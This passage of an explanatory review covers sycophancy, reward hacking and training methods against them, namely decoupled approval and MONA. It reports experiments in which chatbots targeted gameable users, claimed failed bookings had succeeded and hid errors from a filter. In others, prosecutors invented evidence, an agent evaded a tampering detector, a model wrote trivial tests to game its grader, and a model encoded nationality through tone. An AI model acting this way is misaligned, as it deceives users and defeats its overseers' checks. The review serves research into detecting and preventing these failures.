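The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

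The gold score would not have fallen if the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would then still have raised the gold score on average, only more slowly. The proxy's errors must therefore have taken some other form. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

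*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which fit the same formula as reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the limit depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to √min(ln M, K). Developers should therefore let K grow only about as fast as ln M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

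In all these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. The GPT-4o incident seems to have been a different kind of failure. If the new reward had only mispredicted what users would like, people in the A/B test should have disliked the update, but they seemed to like it, and recorded approval probably did rise. Collecting more clicks would have helped OpenAI predict clicks more accurately, but it would not have removed any bias towards agreement from the clicks.

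### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy is still widespread. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each request, the user was leaning towards one decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for that decision than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024.

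*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), a report by Vladimir Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

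Such disagreements are unsurprising, because the result depends heavily on the test. One small model, SmolLM3, scored 43% on a test of whether it abandons correct answers under pressure, 92% on a test of whether it shares the user's opinions and 75% on a test of whether it protects the user's self-image. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the first test, notes that the test changes the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The audit also cites evidence that models respond differently when a user phrases the same belief as a question, and that researchers often rely on AI graders without checking whether people would agree with them.

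*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the source of the SmolLM3 scores, challenges the view that training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. It tests three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On the self-image test, for instance, SmolLM3's score rose from 41% to 77% by the end of that stage, then slipped to 74% after preference training. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

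The 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and found that the training had mixed effects on it. These findings are compatible with the amplification theorem, which predicts a rise only where the reward favours agreement. But because sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, removing human ratings from training would not be enough to prevent it. Yang and colleagues caution that their models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and that stronger models wrote many of the example answers. Those stronger models had been through preference training, so they could have passed on sycophancy that began with human ratings. The results are also weak evidence about GPT-4o, where the problem appeared when OpenAI updated a model that was already in use.

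Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

It is less clear that users want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or give to charity, some after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. This makes it more plausible that the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked something else about the update. But the effects were small, and making an investment decision is not much like asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice,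 which OpenAI says people had begun to do.

The same experiment found that ordinary sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the advice and discount the bias they expect. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this benefit almost disappeared. That is a reason to worry about sudden changes like the one in April 2025, since users who have learned to discount a chatbot's usual flattery may not notice at once that it has increased.

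## Chatbots that learned which users to manipulate

After the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT flattered so many users that OpenAI noticed within days. A chatbot that adapts to each person could learn to behave badly only with the people who reward that behavior, which would be much harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported such chatbots in simulation.

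### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in conversations about risky actions, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to give replies labelled good and less likely to give those labelled bad. They repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

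KTO suits this kind of feedback because chatbot users usually rate one answer at a time, whereas ordinary RLHF needs a choice between two answers. Williams and colleagues don't think the training method matters much. A variant that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The experiments used four settings. In the first, a therapy-style conversation, the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and is tempted to give in. In the second, the user wants to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error message. In the third, the user is unsure about a risky action, such as skipping medication, and later tells the chatbot what they did. In the fourth, the user asks a political question in words that reveal their ideology.

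| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | To encourage the habit the user was struggling with | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Risky action | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

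These are the simulated users' own ratings. The researchers separately measured harmful behaviour, mostly by having GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations, and it rose sharply in all four settings. It usually appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised them because training could reinforce only what the model happened to try, and the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky actions. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

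The booking chatbot invents a confirmed reservation, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' model only hides the error. Some of the dishonesty spread to new tasks. The chatbot trained only on risky actions also lied about bookings, and its average rating there was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was especially unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, since many people trying to quit gambling would rather hear a hard truth. So they divided the users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the bad habit, and others who gave high ratings to one that discouraged it. The chatbot could also read a short profile of each user, similar to the memory that commercial assistants keep.

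Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

| Chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

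Training favours targeting because a chatbot that can distinguish gameable users from the rest can please both groups. A chatbot that encouraged everyone's bad habits would average only about 1.6 in a population with 2% gameable users, because the other 98% would hate it.

The researchers illustrated the result with two profiles of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The profiles differed only in a few character traits. When the profile described Mateo as open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his stress. When the profile described him as easily swayed by the chatbot, the same chatbot told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

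### Why averages and standard tests miss it

A developer who looked only at average ratings would see them rise from 6.74 to 7.13 across the whole population and would have no reason to look for manipulation. About nine-tenths of that gain would come from better-rated replies to the 98% of users who are not gameable. Removing the manipulation, by returning to the chatbot's original treatment of the gameable users, would lower the average by only about 0.04.

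Standard tests also miss this manipulation. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, in which a higher score is worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy about quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, 100% gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
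| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The tests detected some change in the chatbot that encouraged everybody, but the targeted version looked slightly better than the original model. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems or arguments, and half-finished sentences. None includes a profile of a suggestible person with a gambling problem, so they don't trigger the behaviour. The booking chatbot's scores did not change, because the tests contain no failed bookings for it to lie about.

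Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings created one, and its trigger was a type of user.

Direct questions don't reveal much either. A chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable answered that recommending substance use is never excusable, yet it recommended drugs to users whose profiles described them as dependent on its guidance. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had not involved any written reasoning. In one extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the chatbot advised against it in only one of 20 replies. The instructions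 pressed the chatbot hard to explain its motives, so its explanations are weak evidence of why it acted as it did. But they suggest that a monitor looking for a stated plan to win ratings would often find an appeal to the user's welfare instead.

A better test is to give the chatbot the same message with two different profiles and compare the replies, as the researchers did with Mateo. The replies should be much the same. But the tester has to guess which profile detail matters, and it may not be obvious. In a further experiment, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility.

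### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, hoping to keep the chatbot from exploring harmful replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations. But they improved the test scores, to 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxic language. A developer relying on the tests would have thought this chatbot safer than the original model.

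The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they were combined.

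In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. The researchers still rewarded the highest-rated conversations that passed the filter, which were probably the ones that went as far towards encouragement as it allowed.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the filtered chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The user would eventually have found out about a false booking, but might never have learned that the chatbot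 had hidden an error. The filter had access to the error message, and its instructions explicitly gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

### How much the simulated users prove

The most obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the users' weakness into their profiles. They told Claude to give gameable users a trait implying that they were "gullible/overdependent" and easy for the chatbot to convince. The experiment with favourite colours partly answers this objection, since liking red is unrelated to gullibility. In another experiment, the researchers removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from their next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

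But half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. The ratings above give a rough idea of how much easier. If the chatbot puts the probability that a user is gameable at q, the expected ratings are

- encouraging the habit: 8.61q + 1.42(1 − q)
- giving the original model's advice: 4.30q + 6.79(1 − q)

Encouragement has the higher expected rating once q is above about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to raise q that high. If 2% are gameable, it needs to be about 61 times as common. A profile saying that someone treats the chatbot's words as absolute truth could easily be that strong a cue, but a slight difference in phrasing probably could not. The 2% result shows what a chatbot can do with a clear marker of who is gameable. Real users may not have such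 markers, although an assistant that remembers months of conversation might well find some.

It is also debatable whether the gameable users were manipulated at all. Williams and colleagues point out that, despite their profiles, these users were not gullible in how they gave ratings. In the overspending scenario, for example, the model playing the user was instructed that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The chatbot learned which users wanted encouragement and gave it to them, without having to talk them into a high rating. The ratings would still differ from considered approval if real people with these problems later regretted the encouragement. That is plausible, but it is an assumption built into the simulation, which cannot test it. Risky actions are a clearer case of influence, because those users were undecided and the chatbot made them more likely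 to go ahead.

The scenarios also favoured bad behaviour in other ways. The booking tool always failed, and the simulated user's instructions included "The user doesn't like errors", so an honest chatbot had little chance of a good rating. The chatbot's instructions included a note that users would not know about an error unless it told them, but also a ban on inventing ticket details. In the third setting, people who took the risky action always enjoyed it.

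The researchers concede that parts of this are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and that a small minority of users who give flawed ratings would be enough to produce it. They think such a minority is plausible because some people like to hear their views confirmed, some rate an answer before its consequences appear, and some cannot see what the chatbot did. A trial with real users would have meant repeatedly releasing increasingly harmful chatbots to vulnerable people, which would be costly and ethically difficult.

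They also cite the experiment by Wen's team as evidence from real people, and argue that it probably understates the danger. A model usually has no information about the paid grader who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on graders in general. This is a good reason to worry more about users' ratings than about graders', but later criticism of the experiment makes it weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024.

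Some evidence supports the assumption that real people reward bad advisers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. This shows that people may not give such advisers low ratings, but it doesn't show that training on ratings would produce them, because the researchers had instructed the advisers to pursue the objective.

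Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because those platforms may attract more vulnerable users and nobody has shown that the training caused the chatbots' replies.

### Rewarding a change of mind

In an October 2026 experiment, described in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded a model directly for changing someone's mind instead of using ratings. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small language model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the correct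 format. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had made anything up.

With a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the average increase in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 37 to 86 for one with 8 billion. The number of different misaligned tactics per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change their belief, rose by more than 25%. The prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving advice about nutrition.

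Some honest tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward therefore did not require dishonesty, but it did nothing to discourage it. Not every invented claim was a deliberate lie, because the models became worse at identifying their own inventions as false as training went on.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Before training, telling the models which tactics were acceptable reduced their use of misaligned ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the effect faded as training rewarded persuasion. The model's reasoning sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden just before the model used it. Teaching the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at doing so but hardly changed their behaviour.

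Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers gave the models the guidance and also subtracted 0.3 from their reward for each misaligned tactic they used, which reduced the number of such tactics by 55–57%. Training the models first on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reduction to 60–72%. The resulting models were less persuasive than those rewarded only for belief change, but still more persuasive than before training. The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than it reduced distortions of the evidence.

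These results are more encouraging than those from filtering the booking conversations, but the same AI model played the juror, decided which tactics to penalise and counted them afterwards. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be a shift to tactics that this model fails to recognise, much as the booking chatbot replaced obvious lies with discouragement that its filter often missed.

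## Training on approval given in advance

Wei and colleagues penalised their persuasive prosecutors only for tactics that a judging model recognised. Researchers at DeepMind have developed two training methods that should help even when nobody recognises the trick. Both build on Christiano's approval-directed agent. A judge rates how good an action looks, including its long-term consequences, and training uses that rating instead of later rewards. Decoupled approval addresses cases where an agent's action distorts the rating of that action, and MONA addresses cases where an agent prepares now for a high rating later.

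### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could raise its score by making the user easier to satisfy. More generally, an agent that acts in the world may be able to influence any person or device that supplies its feedback, so the rating the learning algorithm receives is the judge's true approval plus some corruption.

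One safeguard would be to have the agent describe each action to the judge and wait for a rating before acting. An attempt at tampering then could not affect its own rating, but someone would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the judge to rate the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

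Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the system records at that step. In ordinary training, the system rates the action the agent took, so working gets 1, pressing the button gets 10, and the agent learns to press it. Now suppose the agent draws one action to take and a separate one to be rated, and currently presses the button 20% of the time. The button then adds an average of 2 to the rating of either action, so working averages 3 and pressing the button averages 2. This difference of 1 stays the same however often the agent presses the button.

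The general argument uses policy gradients, a standard training method that shifts probability towards well-rated actions. Write δ for the judge's true approval of k, c for the corruption that a causes, and g for the direction in which the policy's settings would have to move to make k more likely. The average update is then

average of (δ + c) × g = average of δ × g + (average of c) × (average of g).

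Because a and k are independent, the corruption's average effect on the update is the average corruption times the average of g. The average of g is zero because probabilities must sum to 1, so the policy cannot make every action more likely at once. The average update is therefore the same as it would have been without tampering, although the corruption still makes single updates noisier. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. The differences between these estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

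Both proofs assume that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is too strong for many real settings. They call actions that raise only their own ratings "self-aggrandizing actions". If pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it, and the agent presses it with probability q, pressing gets an average rating of 10q and working gets 1. Training then favours pressing once q is above 10%. Below that, the agent still learns to leave the button alone, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may often still work for this reason. Influence over people is probably more like a self-aggrandizing action than an equal shift in all ratings. For example, an assistant that praises resorts until Marta likes them has raised her rating of praising resorts, not of everything it might do.

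The proofs also assume that the judge's approval is accurate. Decoupling makes accuracy harder because the judge has to rate actions that the agent may never take, and so has to imagine their consequences.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world that stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The simulated judge did nothing to discourage tampering.

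| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

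The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the fall from 78% came with approval alone, without decoupling. Agents that maximised approval one step at a time used blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but did not seek blocks out. Uesato and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on the task, since a single high-level action could set off a long sequence of tampering. Their judge was also unusually well informed, because they built its ratings from an agent trained on the true rewards.

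Using the detector worked worse than using no detector. The detector was a neural network that ended an episode when it estimated the chance of tampering at above 50%. It had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

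### Crediting an action with a forecast

Approval helped on its own because it is short-sighted, and MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) makes this the main safeguard. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. At step i, in state sᵢ, the two methods look for the action aᵢ that maximises

- ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]
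- MONA: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the immediate reward, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A is the judge's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge makes this forecast without seeing the action's results.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward and none is enough alone. The first step sacrifices something now to make the later reward possible. In ordinary training, that later reward also reinforces the first step, even if no human knows how the agent got it. Under MONA, later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps, so the reward for the first step depends only on how useful the judge expects it to be. A judge who does not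 foresee the scheme sees a step that does little for the task, and has no reason to prefer it to a useful one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this. A MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but nothing later, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Both agents still have an incentive to influence the judge's present opinion.

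Their simplest test is Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each move costs 0.01, and the game lasts at most 50 moves. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the first.

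Suppose the agent is four moves from delivering a box, and that turning back to block the camera and then delivering both boxes would take 14 moves. Going straight ahead earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while blocking the camera and delivering both boxes earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86. Ordinary training compares these totals, so the agent learns to block the camera.

For MONA, the researchers simulated a judge with a well-behaved policy that delivers only one box. The judge's approval of a move is the score this policy would get if it took over afterwards. A move towards the hole has a penalty of 0.01 and leaves the policy three moves from delivery, so its approval is 0.97 and its total is 0.96. A first move towards the camera has the same penalty but leaves the policy five moves from delivery, so its approval is 0.95 and its total is 0.94, which is 0.02 lower. The second box does not affect either total, because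 the well-behaved policy would not deliver it. The judge does not need to know that a box can block the camera.

Neural networks trained in the two ways behaved as this calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to a network that already cheated every time, and the network unlearned the cheating. This suggests that MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

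Developers can also let rewards flow back over a limited number of steps. In Camera Dropbox, the agent cheated more often when this horizon was longer. But when the researchers added random errors to the judge's forecasts, an agent with a very short horizon couldn't do the task. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, recalled in a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, that roughly 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour even with noisy forecasts. He had expected the noise to do much more damage.

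### Tests that are too easy

A second experiment used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

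Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. Gemini already programmed well, so to leave room for improvement they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary model had begun writing narrower tests. One problem asked for the first and last letter of every word in a text to be capitals. Nine of the ordinary model's ten tests used a single word and the tenth used empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters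 and so loses 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer.

Ordinary training ended with the higher recorded reward but did worse on good tests that the model had not written. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's score affected training on the step in which the model wrote the tests.

It is less obvious why the MONA model wrote good tests, since ten copies of an easy test are also valid and correct. Filan pointed out to Lindner that trivial tests are also the shortest to write. Lindner answered that the model was not inclined to write them at the start and that MONA did not push it toward them. He also thought the AI grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a grader that judged correctness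 alone. MONA removed the reward for easy tests, but the good tests depended on the model's initial tendencies and on how the grader scored them. A grader that slightly favored short tests might have led the model to write trivial ones.

### Foresight and hindsight

Judges who give approval in advance lack useful information about the outcome. Marta could judge a guesthouse much better after sleeping in it, and a user who saw the failed booking would not approve of the chatbot's false confirmation. To remedy sycophancy, Liang and colleagues have proposed showing judges a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval in advance because a judge who rates outcomes gives the agent a reason to arrange outcomes that rate well. An assistant could do that by changing Marta's tastes before she travels.

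An experiment with invented loan applications shows how this can go wrong. Gemini summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

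The model given ordinary training beat that limit, though it hardly ever mentioned nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For one applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the model described a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

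The researchers then kept the short-sighted training but changed where the approval came from. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the result as the approval. The tone of the summaries soon began to depend on nationality again, this time steering the frozen copy's decisions. MONA's protection therefore requires both short-sighted training and approval that doesn't depend on the outcome, because approval based on the outcome can still reward the model for manipulating it.

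Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest judge asks whether the action would help if the judge had to finish the task, but this rules out any plan the judge could not carry out. They expect it will often be better for the judge to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. A prediction market might forecast more accurately but be less safe. In the loan task, traders could spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid accordingly, and the judge would then approve the summary without learning why they had bid so high. In the approach that depends most on outcomes, the judge waits for the real result and passes it back to every earlier step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

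### What a forecast can still reward

MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as companies usually practise it is already more or less MONA, because it rates and optimises a single response. The flattery in GPT-4o needed no long-term plan, so MONA would not have prevented it. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer, which also takes only one step. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA did not.

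Developers can at least choose the size of a step. Lindner suggested having a judge rate an agent's approach to a research task after an hour of work, instead of rating the result after a day. He would use the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. That length is hard to know, and it presumably shrinks as models get faster and more capable.

Filan put to Lindner a deeper objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a judge reads the first paragraph. The judge correctly expects the book to sell well but does not realise that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda. The judge approves of the paragraph, so short-sighted training rewards the start of a long-term scheme. Lindner accepted that such behaviour could be optimal under MONA but argued that training was unlikely to find it, because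 the early steps of a scheme usually look odd or useless to a judge.

Filan noticed that judges are safe at both extremes. A judge who cannot see that a step leads to high reward will not approve of it for that reason, and a judge who sees the whole scheme and dislikes it will not approve either. The risk comes from a judge who foresees the success but not how it comes about. Lindner agreed, but could not think of a convincing story in which a person who thinks a plan through would foresee only the success. Filan suggested that an AI might set up a company or a program with a goal the judge likes, and the judge could reasonably expect it to succeed without knowing how. Lindner replied that the judge would then be approving an outcome in advance, and that his team had no general answer to how developers should design approval to avoid this. People delegate work this way all the time, so the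 gap seems important.

Even a careful judge can't guarantee that a model won't pursue a long scheme. Farquhar and colleagues note that steps that each look best on their own can lead to a hack by accident, and that a model may have acquired long-term goals for reasons unrelated to its reward. Lindner said they had looked for assumptions that would support a strong guarantee and found none they were happy with.

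MONA may also make systems less capable, though it does not necessarily limit an agent to the judge's own level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an expert's accurate estimate of how well the expert would do after each action, the trained agent performs at least as well as the expert. But the agent will not learn a brilliant plan that the judge cannot appreciate. Their example is the 37th move the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised him and which top players first took for a blunder.

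Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was weaker than it sounds. The commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and people who look about ten moves ahead can understand many of the strange openings programs have invented. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's evaluations to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected MONA to reach well beyond human level in some fields, because he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of. Leike and colleagues also assumed, for reward modelling, that people can recognise good work they could not produce, and the Go experiment would test this with fairly few resources.

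In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by watching for it, and that MONA's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks once developers could no longer do this.

### A learned judge in place of a perfect one

The judge in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Real developers would have to use people, or a model trained to predict what people approve of. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath, an independent researcher, tried the game with a learned judge.

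This judge consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath compared the best run with results the MONA team had released.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect judge | MONA, learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
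| Games with cheating | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Games with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The two zeros mean different things. The agent trained with the perfect judge nearly always did the task properly, while the one trained with the learned judge mostly did nothing useful. Its average score was −0.363, and an agent that wandered about for all 50 moves would get −0.5. Blocking a camera and delivering two boxes takes more skill than delivering one, so an agent that rarely delivers one has little chance to cheat. The agent with the learned judge had also trained for about 1/650 as many steps as the others. Heath says its zero may reflect too little training, and that longer training could bring either competence or cheating. Most of the runs used a single random seed.

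Also, one of the learned judge's classifiers was trained on examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the cheating looks like. Even a long and successful run with this judge would not show whether MONA works in those cases.

The pilot gives almost no evidence that learned approval is safe under MONA, though it does not show that it is unsafe either. Random errors did little damage in the original experiments, but that result is a poor guide to the safety of learned approval. Lindner called random noise a fairly benign model of a judge's mistakes and was more concerned about a systematic bias that happened to favour the first steps of a hack. He doubted that such biases were common but considered the question open. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that learned judges do make systematic errors. Those experiments optimised single answers, so MONA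 would not have removed the problem.

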